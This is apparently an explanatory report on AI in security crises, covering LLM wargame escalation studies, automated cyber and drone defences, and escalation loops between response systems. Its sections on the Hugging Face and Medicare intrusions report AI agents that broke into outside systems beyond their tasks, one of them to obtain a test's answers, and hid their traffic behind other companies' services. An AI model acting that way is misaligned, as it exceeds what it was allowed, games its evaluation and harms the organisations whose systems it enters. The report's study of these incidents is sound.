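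When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coastguard vessels to block the way and lodged a protest at the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression, and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. At other points it used underwater drones to map weak spots in undersea cables and described restricted naval zones as safety measures. In response, some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument.

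ChatGPT kept all this below open conflict, and the attachés recognised the mix of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable acts from real Russian behaviour. But they and four outside experts on Russia who reviewed the game found the simulated Russia too rational, as it never made a nuclear threat or overreacted. One expert remarked that the Kremlin is not always logical and measured. Another compared Russia's real approach to a repeated game of chicken, which was largely missing from the simulation.

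The players also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to apply pressure whatever NATO did. It changed its tools after a NATO move, as its reply to the boarding shows, but the overall pressure rose in the same small steps. A staff that practised only against ChatGPT could come to expect pressure to rise steadily and be unprepared for a sudden attack or retreat.

### How the escalation penalty worked

The prompt probably caused much of this behaviour. It told ChatGPT to weigh Russia's priorities and the influence of institutions such as the defence ministry, then subtract a penalty for escalation. The penalty was the average of three risks: retaliation by NATO, disapproval from China and instability at home. With invented scores from 0 to 10, the choice after Norway's attempt to board might look like this:

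| Move | Gain | NATO risk | China risk | Home risk | Gain minus average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map the cables secretly | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Block the boarding party | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Fire on the boarding party | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

Firing would score highest without the penalty, but the penalty makes the best move one that gains something while keeping all three risks moderate, which roughly describes grey-zone activity. Wolfe also concludes that the weighting rewarded such behaviour over direct confrontation.

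The prompt also let the weights change during the game, but only slightly. For example, if NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. Suppose the ministry rates firing at 10 and blocking at 5. The extra weight then adds 1 point to firing and 0.5 to blocking, so blocking still leads by 4.5 to 2. The weight would have to rise by more than 0.6 for firing to score higher. This may be why NATO's moves made so little difference. Wolfe suggests larger shifts after particular events, such as a much greater appetite for risk after a humiliation.

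Averaging the three risks also understates the danger of some moves. A move certain to bring NATO retaliation would get a penalty of only 3.3 out of 10 if it worried neither China nor the Russian public. A designer who wanted to rule out war would do better to use the largest of the three risks as the penalty.

ChatGPT may not have followed these weights closely, because it received them as written instructions and could apply them loosely. Wolfe also suggests that models trained on a broad range of writing tend towards reasonable, consensus-style answers. The prompt gave Vladimir Putin's regime the greatest weight but did not describe his temper or his appetite for risk. The institute played only one game and never ran it without the penalty, so nobody can tell how much each cause contributed.

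The experts' approval also does not show that the model can predict what Moscow would do next. The experts judged whether the moves looked Russian, and a model can produce moves that do after learning from thousands of articles about Russian pressure on neighbouring countries.

ChatGPT got some details wrong. It cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. ChatGPT also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. Such mistakes do limited harm when a model plays an adversary, since governments sometimes make false legal claims. But if a model were advising the coastal state on boarding the tanker, an invented legal basis could lead officers to break the law.

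### What a few words can change

Elbaum and Panter tested how much the wording of a prompt matters. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed one thing at a time. They ran each version ten times:

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
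| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Prompt asks for thoughts on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Prompt asks for thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Giving the model a summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only about 8%. Making it write about de-escalation before choosing lowered it much more, and the model then chose no nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

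The results show that careless prompts cause some of the escalation in these simulations. But even the best versions grew more escalatory over the 14 days, and the experiment used one small model. It also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a coastal state could get an excellent escalation score by ignoring every ship over its cable.

The same sensitivity is a risk, because wording can also push a model toward escalation. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not change significantly for the other five models. Whoever writes the situation report can therefore influence the advice without changing the list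 of options.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested how prompt wording affects language models' choices in a simulated dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. It counts four actions as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, harsher rhetoric and leaving an alliance. None of these is an attack, so the setting is close to the grey zone. Across 108,427 recorded actions, the models escalated much less often when the prompt framed the dispute in terms of norms. The effect of introducing coercion varied by model. The measure gives harsher rhetoric the same weight as leaving an alliance, so it doesn't show how severely the models escalated.

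The language of the prompt can affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises a fictional nuclear-armed country in a dispute with a country that has no nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds are always the same and the model chooses only in the tenth, so earlier choices can't explain any difference between languages. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the result, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Two allies could give the same model the same facts in their own languages and receive different advice.

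### Asking the same question again

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, ran the largest of these tests. They took 151 scenarios written by experts on international relations, then varied the countries and added sentences to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 1, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers.

In the scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of prompts, the five answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one. An officer would have to ask several times to see this disagreement, and a wide spread of answers would be a good reason to distrust all of them.

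A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, making up between 8% and 22% of answers across the models.

The country receiving the advice mattered more than the added sentences. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen, as Elbaum and Panter summarise it, models gave the most aggressive answers when they played the United States or Britain. The two results may be compatible, since the earlier test was not mainly about nuclear weapons, but they are a reason not to assume that models simply favour Western countries. Some differences between countries may also be reasonable, because their nuclear doctrines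 differ.

For grey-zone cases, the main weakness of this benchmark is its list of options. A model can recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons, but not sending a patrol boat, giving a private warning or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

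### Playing a state and advising one

Rivera, Drinkall, Payne and Wolfe all had the model play a government, while a response system would use it as an adviser. A model playing a role tends to match the character in its prompt. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so a model that behaved dramatically was partly following instructions. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, which suggests that the character sketches did not fully determine the models' behaviour.

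When a model only advises, a person can reject its bad recommendations, although people often defer to machines. But an adviser can also do harm without recommending anything extreme, for example by leaving the best option off its list. A direct test of whether the role changes a model's answers would give one model the same crisis twice, once as the coastal state's government and once as that government's adviser, and compare the results.

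Comparisons with people are scarce too. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to their scenarios, and Drinkall leaves comparing human and model targeting decisions to future work. The attachés in the Svalbard game played against ChatGPT rather than taking its role. Without knowing how people would respond in the same position, it is hard to tell whether a model is unusually aggressive or the scenario would push anyone towards force.

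All these findings are limited by the age of the models tested. Rivera's GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the wargame of November 2025 used a model that was already old. Developers have since replaced most of the models that Payne and Jensen tested. Newer models may be more or less restrained, and comparing scores across these studies can't show which, because each study used its own scale and scenarios. An agency that wants to use a particular model has to test that version, with its own prompts and in its own language.

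### Untested: false alerts

The coastal state most needs to know whether a model over-reacts when an alert is ambiguous or wrong. None of these studies measures that, and no published experiment appears to. Drinkall says his simulation leaves out uncertain information.

The accidents in Payne's games come closest to false alerts. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that suffered the accident knew it was one. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games. These accidents differ from false alerts because the opponent was reacting to something that had really happened, even though nobody had intended it.

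One of Payne's scenarios also opens with an intelligence warning that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear strike. Gemini reached strategic nuclear war by the fourth turn of one such game. In another, Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and began by pulling its forces back to their pre-crisis positions. Every version of the warning included claims that the evidence was credible and that hesitation meant destruction, so Payne could not measure how much a model's choice depended on the quality of the evidence.

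The tanker case could provide a proper test. Researchers would give a model the same report many times, changing only the reliability of the alert. Such alerts would be right 1.8% of the time in one version, as with the single detector described earlier, and 62% of the time in the other, as with two independent sensors. With the costs used earlier, boarding makes sense only if the alert has more than a 33% chance of being right, so a good adviser would almost never recommend it in the first version and usually would in the second. A model that recommended boarding equally often in both would be responding to the alarming story rather than the odds. The options should also include waiting for the satellite image, since otherwise the model would have to choose between acting and doing nothing on every doubtful alert.

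## Responses carried out without human approval

The coastal state has about 13 minutes to decide what to do about the tanker. But an intruder in a computer network can copy a file of passwords in seconds, and an attack drone flying at 180 km/h covers 3 km a minute. By the time an officer has woken up and read an alert about either, a response may no longer help. Defenders therefore set some rules in advance and let software apply them.

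### Detecting an intruder

Like the ship detectors described earlier, network defences look for either known patterns, such as files and commands from past attacks, or departures from normal activity. For example, a clerk's account that usually opens 20 files a day might open 4,000 at three in the morning.

Some defenders now add a language model that reads security alerts and picks out the serious ones. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, caught an intruder this way in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the system flagged the break-in by correlating several alerts, none of which revealed it alone.

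The intruder was a swarm of AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves. They left more than 17,000 recorded events over a weekend. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which later found that they had gone from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

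Its staff also used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. But the commercial models they tried first blocked their requests, because the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. A government that builds its automated defences on a hosted model could have its requests blocked in the same way during an attack.

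### From blocking traffic to entering foreign computers

In the invented example, someone broke into the cable company's network two days before the tanker passed. Suppose the company's software notices an unknown program on an engineer's laptop sending data to a server abroad. It could take any of these steps:

| Step | What the software does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops all traffic to and from the server | The company's network |
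| Isolate | Cuts the laptop off from other machines | The company's network |
| Mislead | Offers the intruder false files | The company's network |
| Track | Plants a marked file that reports where someone opens it | Possibly the intruder's computer |
| Enter | Breaks into the server to see what is on it | Another country |
| Neutralise | Deletes the hostile program or disables the server | Another country |

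The earlier rule for when to act on an alert explains why companies readily automate the first step. If wrongly blocking a connection costs €10 and a successful intruder would cost €100,000, blocking makes sense whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 0.01%. Isolating a laptop might cost €500 in lost work, which raises the threshold to 0.5%. If isolating a machine that runs the whole cable network would cost €200,000, the threshold is 67%, and the company would probably want an engineer to decide.

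Even blocking an address can inconvenience people abroad, because an innocent customer may share it, but the company is only refusing connections to its own network. The marked file is a borderline case, since it makes a computer in another country send a signal. Entering the server clearly affects another state, because the software then operates a machine on that state's territory, probably against its law and with the machine's owner unknown.

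Once blocking and isolation have stopped the theft, a person can usually take time over the later steps, so speed is also a weaker reason to act without human approval. The main exception is a server that is attacking many other victims or is about to start a larger attack, because the coastal state cannot isolate machines that belong to someone else.

### What Snowden said about MonsterMind

In August 2014, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, who had leaked many of its documents, described a programme called MonsterMind that would have automated both the detection of cyberattacks and the response to them. According to the passage of his Wired interview reproduced in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014), the software would watch for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign attack and block the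 attack from entering the country. Systems that did this had existed for decades, but MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

Snowden's main concern was that a fully automatic system could misidentify the attacker, because attackers often route their traffic through third countries (The Moscow Times, 2014). Suppose MonsterMind detected 1,000 attacks, all real, and 900 came through hijacked computers. Blocking would be the right response every time, but counterattacking the visible source would hit an innocent owner 900 times.

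No one has confirmed whether the NSA ever finished MonsterMind, whether it could strike back, or what a strike would have done. Reports from that week differ on its status. Zetter (2014), writing for Wired, called it a programme under development and said details were scant, while The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* said the agency had planned it. All these reports depend on Snowden's account. MonsterMind therefore illustrates the danger clearly, but it is not evidence that any government has automated retaliation.

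### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan has legalised entering foreign servers but requires approval, which MonsterMind did not. Its parliament passed two laws in May 2025, and the government launched the programme on 1 October 2026. When police or the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, detect signs of a serious attack, they may hack into the servers involved and delete harmful programs, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026).

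Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025) describes the approval rules in the bill. Specially designated police officers need an independent commission's approval before they act. If the targeted server is abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister first. The prime minister can bring in the Self-Defense Forces against a sophisticated foreign attack on the government or critical infrastructure, also with the commission's approval. But in an emergency, police and military may act first and notify the commission afterwards. The Record reported that the commission would authorise every offensive operation in advance, omitting this exception.

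If most serious attacks unfold within hours, officials might come to use the emergency exception for most of them, and the commission would then mainly review operations that had already happened. This is an inference, because the programme has been running for only about two months and there is no record yet of how often officials use the exception.

The bill requires software to filter the communications data the government collects, keeping only what relates to cyberattacks, so that officials see as little private correspondence as possible. People then decide whether to enter a server.

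But the power to collect this data will take effect by 23 November 2027, more than a year after the power to neutralise servers, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, officials must rely more on reports from companies and allies. The law also covers only communications that cross Japan's borders, although *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the government was considering extending it to domestic ones.

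Recorded Future, a company that sells information about cyber threats, reports that 99.4% of the attack packets Japanese agencies observed came from overseas addresses. This figure supports the focus on foreign traffic, but the share of attackers who were overseas may differ, because an address identifies only the last machine the traffic appeared to come from. A Japanese officer who deletes a program from a hijacked server in a third country may be removing the right program but acting in a country that is not responsible for the attack. Whether that is lawful depends partly on the law of countermeasures.

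### American policy in 2026

The United States is also moving towards disrupting attackers abroad, and its policy mentions AI more directly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes the six pillars of the strategy the White House published on 6 March 2026. The strategy calls for using AI agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security, which publishes legal analysis, objects that offensive agents need technical and legal limits to prevent loss of control and unintended escalation. It adds that the danger from such agents is already real, since a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code against 30 organisations in a campaign that became known in November 2025.

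A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 goes further by letting private companies take part. Companies that pass a vetting process may break into the systems of foreign criminal groups to spy on them or disrupt them. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) describes the limits:

- Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing.
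- They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.
- A company must put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract.
- A company that finds it has unintentionally targeted an American, or a system in the United States, must stop and report it.

The memorandum therefore does not allow companies to "hack back" on their own initiative, as Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) stresses. If a company wanted its software to strike automatically, the directors would have to approve the operation beforehand, and how much the software could do without further approval would depend on how broadly they could define that operation. The government had until 11 October to write the detailed procedures, according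 to Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* that the programme excludes hackers directed by a foreign state. This is a sensible way to keep companies out of conflicts between governments, but it works only if someone can identify such hackers. The people behind Olympic Destroyer disguised a Russian military operation as North Korean, and an intelligence service could also pose as a criminal gang. A company that attacked the supposed gang would then be attacking a foreign government with the US government's written approval. In *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, Coker (2026) reports similar warnings about misattribution and escalation.

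### Drones over Poland and European airports

Defenders against drones also have little time, but a mistake can kill people directly. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Many were cheap decoys without explosives. Polish and Dutch fighter aircraft shot several down, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Poland called the incursion deliberate. Russia denied aiming at Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent the drones off course. Polish officials later indicated that a missile from a defending aircraft, not a drone, had probably damaged a house in the village of Wyryki.

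Copenhagen airport closed for almost four hours on 22 September after reports of drones, and Danish police could not say who had flown them. Munich stopped flights on two nights in a row in early October, and Brussels temporarily closed its airport in November. The problem continued through 2026, with the closures in Luxembourg and Cologne described earlier.

A state controls its own airspace, but its police and soldiers usually need a national law that permits them to shoot in peacetime. Under the main treaty on civil aviation, states must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and lawyers disagree about how far this protects aircraft with nobody on board. Several governments have loosened their rules. Lithuania's parliament gave its army wider powers to shoot down intruding drones in September 2025, and Germany's cabinet backed a similar power for the federal police the following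 month.

Shooting down a drone can be unwise even when the law allows it. Romania already had a law permitting this when a Russian drone flew through its airspace for about 50 minutes on 13 September 2025. The fighter pilots had authority to fire but held back because of the risk to people below. Danish police gave a similar reason for not shooting down drones at Copenhagen Airport, where passengers, parked aircraft and fuel tanks were close by.

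Current drone defences mostly automate the steps before the decision to fire. Once the software classifies a radar track as a probable drone, it can point a camera at the object. Some systems can also start jamming its radio link automatically, although jamming near an airport can interfere with other equipment. Firing a weapon over a city or an airport normally requires a person's order, and military rules on human judgement add further conditions. The Merops interceptor, a small drone that Poland and Romania began deploying in late 2025, automates part of what follows the order. A crew launches it, and its software can guide it to the target if jamming cuts the connection.

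False alarms are a good reason to keep automatic responses limited to minor actions. If an airport's radar tracks 500 birds a night and the software mistakes 0.2% of them for drones, it will raise an average of one false alarm a night. Pointing a camera at a gull causes almost no disruption, but closing the runway each time would soon make the airport unusable.

Human observers can also mistake other objects for hostile drones. After thousands of reports of drones over New Jersey in late 2024, American federal agencies concluded that the sightings included lawful drones, ordinary aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. The drone sightings that closed Oslo's airport may also have been mistaken. A star would not appear as a drone on radar, but software could misclassify a helicopter or light aircraft as one, and a gun that fired automatically as a result could kill the people aboard.

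### The entry into Australia's Medicare portal

An intrusion can also be real and unauthorised without a government or criminal behind it. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

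A security analyst who saw only those actions could easily have mistaken them for the work of a foreign intelligence service preparing a larger break-in. But nobody in the Australian government noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of its own test and training runs, and had documented it by 12 August. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later.

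The agency's security team, with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them, confirmed by 15 September that the weakness existed. That made OpenAI's account of the method credible, but it could not show why the agent had used it. To establish that, investigators needed OpenAI's records of which task it had given the agent and what the agent did next. The government also opened a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

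They also had to check other sites that OpenAI's agents had visited. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that three more sites were on the initial list, including the health institute's, but the deputy prime minister said access to them had turned out to be entirely normal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

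### How two companies traced the Hugging Face intrusion

The evidence of who was responsible is stronger in the Hugging Face case because two companies at first investigated it separately. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

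On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity during a test of OpenAI models' hacking skills. The next day, OpenAI staff searched an outside storage account that the agents had used and found passwords and access keys for Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because an intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded from these matches that its agents were probably the attackers, and said so publicly on 21 July.

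The agents breached Hugging Face's systems because they were trying to solve the test and had worked out that the company might hold the answers. OpenAI could reconstruct this from its records, and brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

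Both explanations depended on the operator coming forward. A company has an interest in calling an intrusion an accident, so the matching credentials are stronger evidence than its assurances. If the operator stays silent, the victim may know exactly what happened and still have no good way to rule out that a state was responsible.

### What automatic retaliation might have hit

Neither intrusion set off an automatic counterstrike, so the likely effects of one can only be inferred. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents hid behind other people's services. They relayed traffic through an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and passed commands to the hijacked machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face. Software that struck back at the nearest visible source would probably have damaged Modal's customer or Hugging Face itself, while the agents continued from somewhere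 else.

In Australia, a counterstrike would probably have hit computers belonging to a company in an allied country, or to a firm that rented machines to that company. But no system raised an alert in June, so automatic retaliation would not have begun, and a faster response would not have helped without better detection.

Blocking and isolation would have worked whoever was responsible. If the Medicare portal had cut the connection at the first strange command, it would have stopped a spy, a thief or OpenAI's agent. Retaliation makes sense only when the defender knows who the intruder is, and establishing that took weeks in one case and required both companies to cooperate in the other.

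These incidents also weaken some familiar signs of a state attack. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, which analysts have often taken as a sign of a well-funded government team. They also worked through a weekend and used many machines at once. As more companies run capable agents, a skilled break-in becomes weaker evidence of a hostile government.

In the tanker's case, the 19.5% probability of sabotage after the break-in at the cable company depended on such break-ins being rare in weeks without sabotage. If stray AI agents made break-ins three times as common in those weeks, the probability would fall to about 7.5%.

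## When two response systems escalate against each other

So far the coastal state's software has dealt mainly with people, such as a tanker's captain or foreign ministry officials. If the large state also has a response system, each system's actions become the other's input.

Suppose the coastal state answers every hostile act with one a times as large, and the large state answers with one b times as large. An act of size 1 then draws a reply of size a, which draws a counter-reply of size ab. The product ab is the loop gain, the factor by which an act grows or shrinks in one full exchange:

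size after n exchanges = (ab)ⁿ × size of the first act

| a and b | Loop gain | Size after 10 exchanges | Size after 20 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 | 45 |

A false alarm can set off a series of real replies. If each reply is 0.9 times as large as the act it answers, the replies shrink, but together they can do 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … = 9 times as much harm as the imagined act would have done. If each reply is 1.1 times as large, the total has no limit, even though each side responds with only a tenth more than it received.

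The gain is the product of the two sides' response ratios, so one side can bring it below 1 alone. If the large state always answers with 1.25 times what it received, the coastal state has to keep its own ratio, *a*, below 0.8. The same reasoning supports a conclusion from a tabletop game run by two American research institutions, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense reports that the participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refused to.

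### The $23 million biology book

Two pricing programs produced a loop of this kind on Amazon in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules behind them.

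Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the new figure. Each daily cycle therefore multiplied both prices by a loop gain of 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268, an increase of about 27%. The more expensive copy peaked at $23.7 million on 18 April. At that rate of increase, a price takes 51 days to get there from $135. Somebody evidently noticed the next day, and the cheaper copy dropped to $106.23.

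Each rule made some commercial sense. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if a customer ordered one, so its price had to cover that purchase. Prices kept rising even though one program undercut the other every day.

Testing either pricing program against a fixed price would have found nothing wrong, because the program would have changed its own price once and stopped. Testing a response system only on recordings of past incidents misses escalation in the same way. The recorded adversary can't react to the system, so the test measures only how the system reacts to the adversary.

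### Equal retaliation goes wrong too

An obvious safeguard is to answer every act with an equal one, so that a = b = 1. Game theorists call this rule tit-for-tat and have studied it mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. With the usual scores, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

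Two such players cooperate forever if nobody makes a mistake. But suppose that each move comes out wrong with probability e. If p is the chance that one player cooperated in the last round, the chance that the other cooperates in the next is

next p = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

When two players both use tit-for-tat, each copies the other's last move, so a single mistake starts a cycle of retaliation that only another mistake can end. If each move has a probability e of being flipped by mistake, the rate of cooperation eventually settles at 50% for any e between 0 and 1, however small. With an error rate of 1%, cooperation falls from 100% to about 68% after 50 rounds and 57% after 100. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

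Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity. With the same 1% error rate, the players cooperate about 92% of the time if both let one defection in ten go unanswered, and 97% of the time if they forgive one in three.

A player that forgives too often can be exploited. A player who defects once against a cooperative partner gains 2 points (5 instead of 3), but loses 3 points in the next round if the partner retaliates (0 instead of 3). Defecting therefore gains points on average only if the partner retaliates less than two times in three, so with these scores a player can safely forgive up to a third of defections. A coastal state would have to guess at the scores, and it could safely forgive less often if its opponent gained more from each cable it damaged.

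Another repair is contrition, in which a player who defected by mistake accepts the punishment without hitting back. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works well against players who have not adapted to noise, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have. But they studied errors in carrying out a choice, whereas a false alarm is an error in perceiving the other side's choice. If the coastal state doesn't know its alert was false, it will believe its retaliation was justified and see no reason for contrition, so generosity looks like the safer repair for detection systems.

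In these games both sides usually move at once, whereas states tend to act and reply in turn. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) examined simple strategies in a turn-by-turn game with errors. Some populations of these strategies settled into constant defection. In the cooperative population, the dominant strategy punished a defection once and then tried to cooperate again, even if the opponent had defected a second time. For the coastal state, that would mean recalling the patrol boat after one patrol and waiting to see what the large state did.

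### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula counts exchanges regardless of how long they last. At a gain of 1.21, an act doubles in about four exchanges, which gives the two governments most of a month to notice if each exchange takes a week, but only about 20 seconds if each takes five seconds. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) list decision times of hours among the reasons the Cold War's proxy conflicts never became wars between the great powers, and they expect AI to shorten those times. They also credit direct communication and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines, so it is unclear how much slow decision-making contributed on its own.

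Delay can also do harm. If the other side's reaction takes an hour to arrive, a system that checks every ten minutes might classify its first response as ineffective and send five more.

Thresholds can stop a loop that would otherwise grow. If both states ignored any act smaller than 2, a false alarm of size 1 would draw no response even with a gain of 1.21, but one of size 3 would still start the spiral. Real responses also come in steps. The coastal state can send a patrol boat or keep it in port, but it can't send a fraction of one, so its smallest available reply may be larger than the act.

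Governments also misread each other. Suppose two governments each intend to respond to a hostile act with one 0.9 times as large, but see every act as 20% larger than the other side intended. The true loop gain is then 0.9 × 1.2 × 0.9 × 1.2 ≈ 1.17, so their responses grow nearly fivefold in ten exchanges while both believe they are winding the dispute down.

The model's single scale of "size" is perhaps its weakest part, because states reply to acts in one domain with acts in another. Even a single boarding had very different consequences for the two states in the earlier example. There is no common measure for comparing a severed cable with cancelled landing rights or a broken network. Engineers on each side have to invent their own measure to program a "proportionate" reply, and the two measures will differ.

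Leaders can also change a and b at any time. A president may let an insult pass, or may retaliate at three times the scale because the public is angry. This makes the model useless for predicting a particular crisis. It is better suited to software, which applies the same rule until somebody changes it.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American shares lost nearly $1 trillion within minutes and regained most of it almost as fast. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, a fund had started a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program matched its sales to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

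High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The exchange that ran the futures market disputed how much of the crash the fund had caused, but the regulators' account shows how one program can speed up another without any trader intending it. The fall stopped after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

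Markets had safeguards that states lack. The exchanges could suspend trading, and they later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Nobody can undo a boarding or order two navies to stop for five seconds. A falling price also attracts bargain hunters, whose buying pushes it back up, but no similar force counteracts a hostile act.

Unlike trading programs, two governments know whom they are dealing with and can telephone each other. Their ships need hours to arrive, and a ministry sends perhaps a few messages a day, while trading programs exchange thousands a second. The comparison is therefore closest for network defences, which act in seconds, and fairly weak for patrol boats.

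### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) explores the problem through a wargame with human players. The game is set in a future where China is the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance it, and all four countries have AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the lead researcher, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast.

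The Sasakawa Peace Foundation retells the game move by move:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system. It had little effect, because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system.
2. The United States and Japan held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
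3. On instructions from its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans were bewildered and saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, used AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
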